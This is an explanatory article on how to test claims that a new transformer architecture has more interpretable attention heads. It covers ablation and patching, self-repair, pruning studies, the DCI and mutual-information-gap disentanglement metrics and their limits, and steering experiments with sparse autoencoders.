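# Measuring whether a new language-model architecture is more interpretable as well as better performing: disentanglement metrics for attention heads

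## What must be shown when a new architecture is called interpretable?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most large language models. Its developers choose the network's layout, called its architecture, and training then sets the numerical weights, often billions of them. Nobody writes down the steps the trained model takes to get from a text to a prediction, so interpretability researchers try to recover them. Much of their work deals with attention heads, units that work in parallel in each layer and carry information from earlier words to later ones.

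A model would be far easier to study if each attention head had one recognisable job. Heads in ordinary transformers rarely divide the work so neatly, so some researchers have changed the architecture, hoping for a cleaner division. Some of them claim that their new model both predicts text better than an ordinary transformer and divides its internal work into parts that a person can examine.

### From text to prediction

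A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron, which processes each position by itself. Both parts add their results to the vector, which researchers call the residual stream.

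After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each input position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The user sees only the token that follows the last position. To write a sentence, the model appends that token to the input and runs again, repeating this until the sentence is complete.

Validation loss measures how good these predictions are. Developers take text that they kept out of training, look up the probability $p$ that the model gave to each token that really came next, and average the negative logarithms:

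$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, so a model with those two results has an average loss of about 1.50. Lower is better. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is $e^L$ for a loss of $L$, so a loss of 2.30 corresponds to a perplexity of 10. Both measures summarise the model's output and don't show which part of the model did what.

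### What a head computes

At each position a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The query at the current position $i$ meets the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$. Their dot product, divided by the square root of the key length $d$, is a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

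Scores of 2, 0, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.61, 0.08, 0.22 and 0.08. The weights are positive, sum to one, and form the head's attention pattern. The head averages the values with these weights, then multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, the output projection, so that the result fits the residual stream. Queries and keys determine where the information comes from, while values and the output projection determine what the head copies and in what form. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that these two operations are separable, so a picture of the attention pattern shows only half of what a head does.

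Textbooks usually describe an attention layer as concatenating its heads' outputs and multiplying the result by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to splitting the matrix into one block per head, so that each head computes its own output and the layer adds all of them to the residual stream.

A small invented example shows why the sum matters for interpretability. The input is the four tokens "Anna called Ben because", and the model has two heads and a residual stream of two numbers. The first number raises the score of "Anna" as the next token, and the second raises the score of "Ben". Each head copies (1, 0) from "Anna", (0, 1) from "Ben" and nothing from the other two tokens. Here are two models that fit this description, seen at the last position and leaving out what the stream already held.

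| | Weight on Anna, called, Ben, because | Output (Anna, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, head 1 | 0.80, 0.05, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.10 |
| Model A, head 2 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.60, 0.25 | 0.10, 0.60 |
| **Model A, sum** | | **0.90, 0.70** |
| Model B, head 1 | 0.45, 0.10, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.45, 0.35 |
| Model B, head 2 | 0.45, 0.10, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.45, 0.35 |
| **Model B, sum** | | **0.90, 0.70** |

In model A, each head mostly handles one name, while in model B both heads handle the same mix of names. Later layers receive (0.90, 0.70) in either case, so the two models make the same prediction and have the same loss on this text. A low loss therefore gives no reason to expect each head to specialize in one name.

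Heads in real models need not collide as they do in this example, because each works with relatively few dimensions, often 64 or 128, and the stream is wide enough for two heads to write to separate parts of it. But real models are harder to interpret in another way, because the numbers in the stream are unlabeled. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A researcher can record each head's output before the addition, which would distinguish A from B here, but in a deep model that doesn't show how dozens of later layers used it.

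### Patterns, causes and interventions

Attention patterns are easy to plot and often look meaningful, and early work tended to read them as explanations. Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe how that reading was challenged in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could produce the same predictions, and Serrano and Smith found only a weak link between the weight on a token and its importance by other measures. An attention pattern shows a correlation between a word's appearance and the weight a head puts on it. Finding out whether the output causally depends on the head requires changing the head and seeing what happens.

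*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) gives a clear example from a model that works on tables of data rather than language. On a multiplication task, two heads in the first layer had about equally concentrated attention (both had an entropy of 0.22, where lower means more concentrated), but only one had a large effect when the researchers removed it.

Ablation means removing a component and measuring the change. The crudest form sets the head's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a dataset. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside the network. Ablation distinguishes the two invented models. Before ablation, both put "Anna" ahead of "Ben" by 0.20. In model A, removing head 1 puts "Ben" ahead by 0.50, while removing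 head 2 increases the lead for "Anna" to 0.70. In model B, removing either head leaves "Anna" ahead by 0.10.

Patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, such as "The Louvre is in", and saves its internal activations. The model then runs on "The Colosseum is in" with one saved activation copied over its counterpart. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", that component carried information about the landmark. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Copying from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would show where the model represents the language, and swapping "in the city of" for "in the country of" would show where it represents the requested attribute.

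The direction of the copying also matters. Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly but fails on a corrupted version of it. Copying from the corrupted run into the correct one tests whether a component is necessary, while copying the other way tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show how much the results can differ. If a behaviour needs both of two heads, breaking either one destroys it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either head is enough, restoring one repairs the behaviour but breaking one changes nothing, so an experimenter who only breaks single heads will miss the role of both.

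Something close to that second arrangement occurs in real language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after one layer of attention heads is ablated, a later layer appears to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, so later components have made up about 0.3. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) adds that deletion tests only one intervention strength, so it cannot distinguish a backup that switches on from a component that was always responding in proportion to its input. The paper varies the strength instead. Self-repair complicates comparisons between two architectures because the one that repairs itself less will show larger ablation effects, even if its heads are no more separate.

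### The early findings on roles and pruning

The idea that attention heads have distinct roles owes much to two papers from 2019. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) studied translation models whose encoder, the half that processes the source sentence, had 48 heads. It identified three roles. Positional heads put their largest weight on the same relative position, such as the previous word, at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads linked words in a grammatical relation at least 10% more accurately than a baseline that always guessed the most common distance between them. One head in the first layer pointed to the rarest words in the sentence.

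Without the baseline, two syntactic heads in the English–Russian model trained on news-type data from the WMT collection would have looked about equally good at identifying grammatical relations. The best head for getting from a verb to its object was right 78% of the time, against 41% for the baseline. The best head for getting from a noun to its adjective was right 74% of the time, against 72% for the baseline.

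Voita and colleagues then attached a gate to each encoder head and continued training with a penalty on open gates. They could close 38 of the 48 gates with a loss of 0.15 BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. On film subtitles, 4 heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model. The heads with identifiable roles tended to be pruned last. But the encoder was still training during pruning, and some heads changed function. Positional heads, for example, began to track syntax as well after other heads were removed. The heads that remained after heavy pruning were therefore partly a product of the pruning, and they were less specialised than before.

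Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads without retraining. When they removed each of the 96 encoder heads in an English–French model individually, only 8 removals changed the BLEU score by a statistically significant amount, and half of those improved it. Most layers could be reduced to a single head with little loss, but doing this to the last layer linking the decoder to the source sentence lowered BLEU by at least 13.5 points. When they removed heads from across the whole model together, they could remove about 20% in the translation model and 40% in BERT, a model for classifying and analysing text, before performance dropped sharply. Far fewer heads could therefore be removed together than individually, as one would expect if heads can compensate for each other's removal.

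Later work also found that many heads can be removed without hurting benchmark performance, but those heads are not necessarily redundant. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) switched off 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2-XL, an older language model from OpenAI. Perplexity on a Wikipedia benchmark improved from 10.08 to 9.16, whereas removing the same number of heads at random raised it to 146.82. Some of the improvement probably comes from choosing the heads using other text from the same benchmark. The pruning also cut the number of training passages the model could reproduce word for word by 91.5%, so the removed heads had been doing something that the benchmark did not measure. Using a different benchmark also changed which heads appeared redundant.

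Researchers have offered several possible explanations for why so many heads can be removed. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) points to heads that put most of their attention on the start-of-text marker, which absorbs unneeded attention weight. In the simplified mathematical model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), which uses a modified softmax, roughly one head is needed per hidden feature of the data and the rest are spare. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, argues that splitting a fixed budget among many small heads reduces interference between the relations a layer stores, so having many heads can be useful even if many can be removed afterwards. He also describes heads in large models as having several functions that vary with context, which would make a single role per head the exception.

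### Three claims in one

Calling a new architecture both better and more interpretable involves three claims: it performs at least as well as an ordinary transformer, its parts are more separated, and the separation helps people predict or change what the model does. Any one of these claims can be false while the other two are true.

Performance is the easiest to measure, and it can suffer. In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) restrict the mixing between heads and report a validation loss 2.5% to 7.9% above their unrestricted baseline. Even an equal or lower validation loss is an average, so it can hide the disappearance of a specific behaviour. The pruned GPT-2-XL had better perplexity but had lost nearly all of its ability to recite memorised passages. That change may be welcome, but a benchmark that misses it could also miss an unwelcome one.

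The invented models A and B make the same predictions but differ in separation. The strict form of separation, functional disentanglement, requires each head to affect few functions and each function to depend on few heads. Distinct attention patterns do not establish this, as the two equally focused heads in the table model show. Prunability does not establish it either, because a model may have many idle heads and a few that each perform five functions.

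Researchers test usefulness the least, perhaps because doing so requires people or a practical task. Lincroft and colleagues gave 61 non-experts either their patching tool or an existing interactive guide to transformers, then compared what the two groups had learned, but the results were inconclusive. The study tested a tool rather than an architecture, but it suggests that exposing a model's internals does not by itself produce measurable understanding.

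A practical task can give a firmer answer. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads in a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, that matter most for retrieving details from long texts. They kept full attention for those heads and gave the others a substitute that needs less computation. They report that a model with seven substitute heads for every full-attention head matched the long-text performance of a design that mixed whole layers at three to one. Knowing what the heads do changed how they built the model. But that knowledge came from an existing transformer that nobody had redesigned for interpretability, so the case for a new architecture has to be that it lets people do more than they already can with the old one.

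## What counts as functional disentanglement of attention heads?

The word "disentangled" comes from research on image models, where it describes a representation that encodes the properties of a picture separately, for example with one number for the size of a face and another for the colour of the eyes. Applied to attention heads, it can refer to their attention patterns, the information they carry, their causal effects, or how far a person can control them individually. People can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

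Attention patterns are the easiest to compare. One head may attend mostly to the previous word while another attends to the start of the sentence. To compare the information heads carry, a researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, on a head's output and checks which properties of the text it can predict. If a probe can predict the tense of a sentence from one head's output but not from another's, the two heads carry different information. Comparing causal effects requires an intervention such as ablation.

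Control is even more demanding. Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) define it in *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* as the ability to set one property of a text, such as its sentiment, to a chosen value with high probability while every other property changes little. They list this separately from the requirement that each property have its own part of the representation.

A head can have a distinctive attention pattern and carry distinctive information without contributing to the function they suggest. Suppose a head always attends to the subject of a verb, and a probe can tell from its output whether that subject is singular or plural. Both facts suggest that the head makes verbs agree with their subjects. But if later layers get the subject's number from another head, ablating this one doesn't affect agreement.

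A claim about function therefore needs evidence of causal effects, which neither probes nor attention patterns can provide. That evidence is enough if developers claim only that their heads do separate jobs. If they also claim that people can edit the model's behaviour through its heads, they have to show control, which means that giving a head new values produces a predictable result. Ablation can't show this because it only removes a head's contribution.

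### Scoring a table of heads and functions

Functional disentanglement requires few functions per head and few heads per function. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed a score for each requirement. They worked with image models that turn a picture into a short list of numbers. They trained a predictor to estimate each known property of the picture from those numbers and recorded how much it relied on each one. This gives a table $R$ in which $R_{ij}$ is the importance of number $i$ for property $j$.

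The same arithmetic works for heads. Each row is now a head, each column is a function, and $R_{ij}$ is the amount by which ablating head $i$ lowers the model's score on function $j$ (ablation being one of several ways to fill the table). With $K$ functions, the disentanglement score of head $i$ is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{k} R_{ik}}$$

Dividing a head's effects by their row total turns them into shares that sum to one. The score is one minus the entropy of those shares, so it is 1 if the head affects a single function and 0 if it affects all of them equally. Here are three invented heads.

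| | Copying a name | Linking a pronoun | Verb agreement | $D_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| Head 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Head 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

The scores are lower than you might expect from the rows. Head 1 has 90% of its effect on one function but scores only 0.64, because even small shares add a good deal of entropy. It can help to convert the entropy into an equivalent number of functions, as perplexity does with a loss. By this measure, head 1 affects the equivalent of about 1.5 functions, head 2 about 1.9 and head 3 exactly 3.

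Eastwood and Williams score the whole model with an average weighted by $\rho_i$, each row's share of the total effect in the table, so that $D = \sum_i \rho_i D_i$. The weights keep "dead" units from counting. If ablating heads 1, 2 and 3 reduces performance by totals of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.06 points, head 3 hardly counts and the model scores 0.56. If ablating head 3 instead reduces performance by 3.0 points and every $D_i$ stays the same, the model scores 0.28. Without weights, the average is 0.35 in both cases.

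Completeness applies the same formula to the columns. With $L$ heads, the score of function $j$ is

$$C_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{L} \tilde{P}_{ij}\log_L \tilde{P}_{ij}, \qquad \tilde{P}_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{l} R_{lj}}$$

and the model's score is the plain average over functions. Duplicate heads show why both scores are necessary. Suppose that two heads in a three-head model affect only copying, by the same amount, and the third affects only pronouns. Every head has a disentanglement score of 1. The completeness of copying, however, falls to 0.37, and the average for the two functions is 0.68. Someone who saw only the disentanglement score would not learn that two heads do the same job. (This assumes that neither duplicate can cover for the other. If they could, both rows would be empty.)

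Completeness is awkward to compare between models with different numbers of heads, because the base of the logarithm is the number of heads. A function that depends equally on 4 heads out of 16 scores 0.5, as does one that depends equally on 12 out of 144. A function split equally between two duplicate heads scores 0.37 in a model with three heads and 0.86 in a model with 144. A comparison of two architectures should therefore also report the equivalent number of heads per function.

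The third score, informativeness, measures how accurately the predictor recovers each property. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) defines it as one minus the average prediction loss, so 1 is the best value, and shows that informativeness can be perfect while disentanglement is zero. If one number stores $a+b$ and another stores $a-b$, a simple linear predictor recovers $a$ and $b$ exactly, yet each number is equally important for both. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues, 2025) makes a related observation about trained image and speech models, which can perform similarly on practical tasks despite quite different internal organisation.

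For heads, the natural counterpart of informativeness is the model's score on each function before any ablation. This score is needed because dividing by the totals discards the size of the effects. An architecture that can barely make verbs agree could still get a high completeness score for agreement if nearly all of the tiny remaining effect came from one head.

### Choices that change the scores

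The formulas assume that every entry is zero or more, but ablation effects can be negative, as some were in the translation model that Michel and colleagues pruned. Eastwood and colleagues warn that an importance measure based on average performance can be zero for a feature that the predictor uses, if the feature helps on some inputs and hurts on others. For example, a head that raises the score of the right answer by one point on half the prompts and lowers it by one on the rest would have an average effect of zero. Taking the absolute value of the effect on each prompt before averaging would reveal the head's influence, but it would also count random noise as an effect.

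Functions measured on different scales cause another problem. Suppose ablating a head lowers performance by half a point each on copying and agreement. Its shares are equal, so it scores 0 on those two functions. But if all the heads together account for 5 points on copying and only 0.5 on agreement, this head supplies a tenth of the copying effect and all of the agreement effect. Dividing each function's column by its total before computing the row shares raises the head's score to 0.56. In their restatement of the framework, Eastwood and colleagues require the importances for each factor to sum to one, which amounts to dividing the columns first.

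The original experiments showed that disentanglement scores are sensitive to the choice of predictor. Eastwood and Williams scored the same image models with a linear predictor and with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. With the linear predictor, InfoGAN had a disentanglement of 0.75 and β-VAE had 0.66. With the random forest, the scores were 0.91 and 0.90, so InfoGAN's lead shrank from 0.09 to 0.01.

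The same score name can mean different things in different papers. *Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement of Text* (2021) gives an algorithm that computes "disentanglement" per factor and "completeness" per dimension, the reverse of the original definitions. A reader who compares scores from two papers should check whether each score takes entropy over factors or over dimensions.

### The mutual information gap

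Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, wanted a metric that did not depend on training a predictor. Theirs uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each known factor $v_k$ they find the unit $z_j$ that carries the most information about it, subtract the information in the runner-up, and divide by the entropy of the factor:

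$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(v_k)}\Big(I(z_{j^{(k)}};v_k) - \max_{j\neq j^{(k)}} I(z_j;v_k)\Big)$$

Here $j^{(k)}$ is the index of the best unit for factor $k$. Suppose the factor is a subject's grammatical number, and singular and plural are equally common, so its entropy is one bit. If the best head carries 0.9 bits about it and the next best carries 0.2, the gap is 0.7, but the gap falls to zero if a second head also carries 0.9 bits. Chen and colleagues subtract the second-highest value to penalize this duplication, because a factor that one unit already captures reliably need not appear in another.

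Much like completeness, the mutual information gap measures whether one unit carries far more information about a factor than any other unit does, but not whether that unit also carries other factors. *FAVAE* (2019) reports that, on a simple dataset of movements, strong regularisation pushed all the factors into a single variable, and the gap became large although nothing was disentangled. The researchers had to exclude such cases by hand. A single attention head that performed every function would get a misleadingly high score for the same reason.

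Mutual information is also limited as evidence about function because it measures what information a head carries, whether or not the model uses it. The hypothetical head with unused information about subjects would score well. Using the gap between the two largest ablation effects in each column instead would keep the gap measure but make it causal.

### Language has no agreed list of functions

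All of these scores require knowing the columns of the table in advance. Eastwood and Williams knew them because they used a graphics program to draw 200,000 pictures of a teapot, varying only two viewing angles and the amounts of red, green and blue. Nobody has a complete list of the factors that vary in English. Zhang and colleagues call the generative features of natural language poorly defined, and Plachouras and colleagues note that the strict definition of disentanglement often fits only toy datasets whose factors are fixed beforehand.

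The choice of functions to include as columns can change the score a lot. A head that affects two functions equally scores 0 if those are the only two on the list. If the researcher adds two functions that the head does not affect, its score rises to 0.5. Splitting a column can lower the score. A head that affects only "copying" on a list of two functions scores 1. If the researcher replaces copying with "copying names" and "copying numbers", and the head affects both equally, its score drops to 0.37. Researchers can't determine from the model's weights whether copying is one function or two, because that depends on how people describe language.

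So a disentanglement score for heads is always relative to a particular list. Researchers can use the score to compare two architectures on the same list, provided they chose the list before they saw which version favoured their model. But the score cannot show that a model's heads are disentangled in general.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no method can learn the right factors from arbitrary data without either a list of them or built-in assumptions.

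A simple case conveys the idea. Take two independent quantities $a$ and $b$, each following the standard bell curve, and define

$$u = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Like $a$ and $b$, $u$ and $v$ are independent and follow the standard bell curve. For any program that draws pictures from $a$ and $b$, another program could draw the same pictures from $u$ and $v$, with exactly the same frequencies. A representation with one number for $a$ and one for $b$ is perfectly disentangled if the first program made the pictures and thoroughly mixed if the second did, and collecting more pictures does not help determine which program made them.

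The theorem extends this beyond bell curves to any two or more independent factors $z$ with a joint density. Infinitely many one-to-one transformations $f$ leave the distribution of $z$ unchanged while making every new factor depend on every old one ($\partial f_i/\partial u_j \neq 0$ almost everywhere). A method that uses only the data can't distinguish $z$ from $f(z)$, so its representation must be entangled with respect to at least one of them.

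*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem does not account for any structure real data may have, and that some methods may naturally favour the right solution. The methods need either supervision or inductive biases (built-in preferences for certain solutions) that suit the data.

An attention architecture is one such bias. Heads are also less arbitrary than the coordinates in the example, because each head applies its own softmax, so mixing two heads would generally change what the layer computes. The boundary between two heads is therefore a real feature of the model, but it may not separate two functions that a person would recognise. This is why a new architecture needs testing against named functions.

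Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 image models, using six methods, six strengths of regularisation and 50 seeds on each of seven datasets. The seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they could not identify the well-disentangled models without the true labels. They also did not find that more disentangled models needed fewer examples to learn a new task. These were small image models, and the details may not carry over to transformers. But if a paper compares one training run of a new architecture with one run of the old, it is hard to tell whether a difference in disentanglement comes from the architecture or from the seed and settings.

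### When concepts overlap in the text

Even with an agreed list, a low score may result from correlations in the data rather than a flaw in the model. If most of the nurses in a collection of biographies are women, a person's profession is evidence of their gender. A component that represents profession accurately will therefore carry some information about gender, and removing that information could make it represent profession less accurately.

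Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, object to the older metrics partly because those metrics assume that the true factors are known and that each should occupy one dimension, which doesn't hold for complex concepts learned from natural data. They add that good disentanglement is unattainable if the concepts themselves are fundamentally entangled. One could go further and argue that perfect separation is sometimes the wrong target, since an architecture that forced overlapping concepts apart might have to discard something true about the text.

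Their alternative measures the purity and interference of a subspace, a set of directions in the model's representation, with respect to any other concept. Purity is high if a probe cannot find the other concept inside the subspace, and interference is low if erasing the subspace leaves the other concept readable elsewhere. They tried this on BERT's representations of biographies labelled with two genders and 28 professions. The subspace for gender was cleanly separate from profession, but a probe could partly read gender from the subspace for profession. A single disentanglement score for the pair would have hidden this asymmetry.

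They also found that two methods of locating a concept gave different subspaces, each holding as much information about the concept as the full representation. BERT evidently stores some of this information more than once, so finding one location for a concept does not show that it is the only one.

The overlap argument is only a partial defence of a messy model. It applies to information, because correlation in text is unavoidable. But two functions can share vocabulary and still depend on different heads, and an ablation experiment can use balanced prompts, in which the concepts are uncorrelated. If ablating a head damages two functions even on balanced prompts, correlation in the prompts can't explain it, though correlation in the training text may be why the model learned to combine them.

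### Separate features without separate control

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested directly whether separate information leads to separate control. They generated English sentences from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules for choosing sentence patterns and words with fixed probabilities. This let them label every sentence for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (negative, neutral or positive) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They used 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. They could also make two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often by repeating certain sentences.

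They ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and looked for the concepts in the activations. Their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each position in the list is called a feature. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder, including SSAE, which learns from the differences between pairs of sentences. They compared these with publicly available autoencoders, raw activations, a randomly initialised autoencoder and probes trained on the labels.

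The first tests measured the correlation between each concept and its best-matching feature, averaged over concepts. Probes did best until the correlation between two concepts in the training data reached about 0.9, while SSAE's score held steady even when the two concepts were perfectly correlated. On the Eastwood scores, all the autoencoders had high disentanglement and informativeness, and a simple predictor was enough to read the concepts. Only completeness was low, because each concept was spread over many features, even though most features responded to one concept. A probe generally kept improving until it had about ten features.

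From these scores the researchers expected that steering a feature, which means setting it to a chosen value while the model runs, might fail to move its concept but would not disturb the others. They set the top feature for each concept value to five times its highest activation in the training data. A probe on the model's last layer then measured the change in the log-odds of every value. Selectivity is the effect on the intended value divided by the sum of the effects on the values of other concepts. Independence divides the same effect by the sum of the effects that the other concepts' features have on that value. At 1, the intended effect equals all the unintended ones combined. These are the averages when the correlation between the paired concepts was weak (0.1):

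| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M: independence | Pythia-70M: selectivity | Gemma-2-2B: independence | Gemma-2-2B: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| SSAE | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

Steering moved the intended concept but also many others. Average scores stayed below 1 under both weak and strong correlation. Some concepts scored much higher, up to 1.67 for independence in Gemma-2-2B, so selective control was possible for those concepts.

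Each ratio compares the intended effect with the sum of the unintended effects, so even a low ratio can reflect a real preference for the target. If the sum covers every value of the other three concepts, it has seven to nine terms, and a selectivity of 0.29 means that the intended value moved two to three times as much as the average unintended one. That preference is still much weaker than the disentanglement scores had led the researchers to expect.

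They then checked whether the features interfered with each other by steering two at once and comparing the result with the sum of their separate effects. The two matched almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00. Two features can therefore act without interacting and still each affect several concepts. For example, if one feature raises past tense by 2 and positive sentiment by 1, and another raises past tense by 1 and positive sentiment by 2, steering both raises each concept by 3. This is the sum of their separate effects, even though each feature affects both concepts.

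The experiment covered only four concepts and used sentences generated from a grammar, which are much narrower than ordinary text. It measured effects with a probe rather than in sentences the model wrote. Setting a feature to five times its normal maximum may also push the model into states it never reaches on its own. The researchers chose the features that best detect a concept in the input, but they cite earlier work suggesting that different features control the output. They also tried selecting features by their gradients, which measure influence on the output.

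The experiment also did not involve attention heads, but the lesson about addition still applies to them. In the invented model B, the two heads' outputs added up exactly, yet both heads did the same mix of tasks.

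## Which measurements show that heads do different work?

Researchers can get the numbers for a table of heads and functions in several ways. The easiest is to look at where a head attends. They can also examine what it writes to the residual stream, or how much the loss depends on its weights. Only changing the head while the model runs shows whether a function depends on it, but the easier measurements help researchers choose which heads and functions to test.

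### Where heads attend

A role score compares a head's attention pattern with the pattern that a particular role would produce. The best-known role belongs to the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. If "Anna Kowalski" appears in a text and "Anna" appears again later, an induction head at the second "Anna" attends to "Kowalski" and makes it more likely as the next token.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) measured this behaviour with a prefix-matching score in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. The model reads a random sequence of tokens that repeats, so it can't rely on familiar phrases. At each token in a repeat, the researcher records how much weight the head gives to the token that followed the previous occurrence. The score is the average of these weights. A head that attends only to that following token scores 1, while one that spreads its attention evenly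 over 50 tokens scores 0.02.

The score covers only the attention half of what an induction head does. A head could attend to "Kowalski" and then copy something useless or something that later layers don't read. The score also can't distinguish two induction heads that handle different kinds of text.

Scores for grammar have similar limits. In a dependency analysis, every word except the main one has a parent, so in "Anna called Ben" the parent of "Anna" is "called". Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, check how often a head's strongest attention link connects a word to its parent. For a grammatical relation $R$, such as subject and verb, the score is

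$$\text{score}(R) = \max_{h,\,d}\ \frac{c_{h,d}(R)}{n(R)}$$

Here $n(R)$ is the number of word–parent pairs with that relation, and $c_{h,d}(R)$ is the number of them in which head $h$ links the word most strongly to its parent. The direction $d$ specifies whether attention runs from the word to its parent or from the parent to the word. The maximum is taken over the heads in all layers.

The researchers used this score to measure how much data heads need before they specialise in syntax. They trained small BERT models, each with four layers of eight heads, on between 1,000 and 60,000 sequences of 128 tokens, with five seeds per dataset size. They scored the heads on 1,000 newspaper sentences. Agreement with syntax rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes, and validation loss changed abruptly over the same range. Heads for the four most frequent syntactic relations appeared at about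 the same dataset size. With too little data, the models overfitted early in training and the syntactic heads never appeared.

Comparing architectures therefore requires as much care with the training data as with the architectures themselves. If a new architecture needs slightly less data to form syntactic heads, its heads could look far more specialised than the baseline's at one dataset size and no different at a larger one.

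The overall version of the score picks a single head and direction for all relations together, so a high value means that one head tracks many grammatical relations, which is closer to the opposite of heads doing different work. The scores for individual relations can pick different heads, but each covers only the best head and doesn't show how many others do nearly as well. Picking the best of 32 heads in two directions also gives 64 chances to score well by luck, so the result needs a baseline, such as the fixed-distance guess that Voita and colleagues used.

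Catteau and colleagues also analysed a simplified mathematical model in which heads can differ without specialising usefully. Two heads must find the one informative token in a sequence of noise. The token carries one signal that stays constant and another that flips sign between sequences, and the heads can use the second signal only if each handles a different sign. With weak regularisation and too little data, the heads became different by fitting chance patterns in the training data, and neither learned the flipping signal. Overfitting of this kind could also produce a large cosine distance between two heads' attention patterns.

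### What heads write

*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) examines the vector that a head adds to the residual stream rather than the head's attention pattern. It compares this vector with the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to turn its final vectors into token scores. Each row is the direction for one token, so a head that writes along the row for "December" directly raises that token's score.

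A head's output rarely matches one row exactly. The method therefore builds an approximation from several rows, using a procedure from signal processing called matching pursuit:

1. Run the model on many prompts and average the head's output over the tokens of each prompt. This gives one vector per prompt.
2. Find the token direction that best matches these vectors across all prompts, adding up the matches without regard to sign.
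3. Fit the vectors as closely as possible using the directions chosen so far, and subtract the fit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on what is left, up to a fixed number of directions.

Suppose the stream has two numbers, with (1, 0) as the direction for "red" and (0, 1) as the direction for "seven". A head writes (4, 1) on one prompt and (−4, −1) on another. Ignoring signs, the total match is 8 for "red" and 2 for "seven", so the method chooses "red" first. Subtracting the fit leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so "red" alone explains 32/34, or 94%, of the variance.

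To find the heads for a concept such as colours or countries, the researchers allow only the directions for a list of words for that concept, and rank the heads by how much of each head's variance these directions explain. When they allowed the whole vocabulary, some heads in the language model Mistral-7B had coherent token lists. The first five tokens for one head were December, July, April, October and February.

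They tested the rankings by multiplying the selected heads' outputs by −1. On a set of trivia questions, they looked for heads associated with country names, which make up just over 6% of the answers. Flipping the signs of eight heads' outputs, 0.8% of the total heads, noticeably lowered performance on questions whose answer was a country, while performance on other questions fell more gradually. Flipping random heads from the same layers had no significant effect. They also selected heads with the Logit Lens, a simpler method that reads token scores directly from a head's output. Flipping those heads lowered performance equally on both groups of questions.

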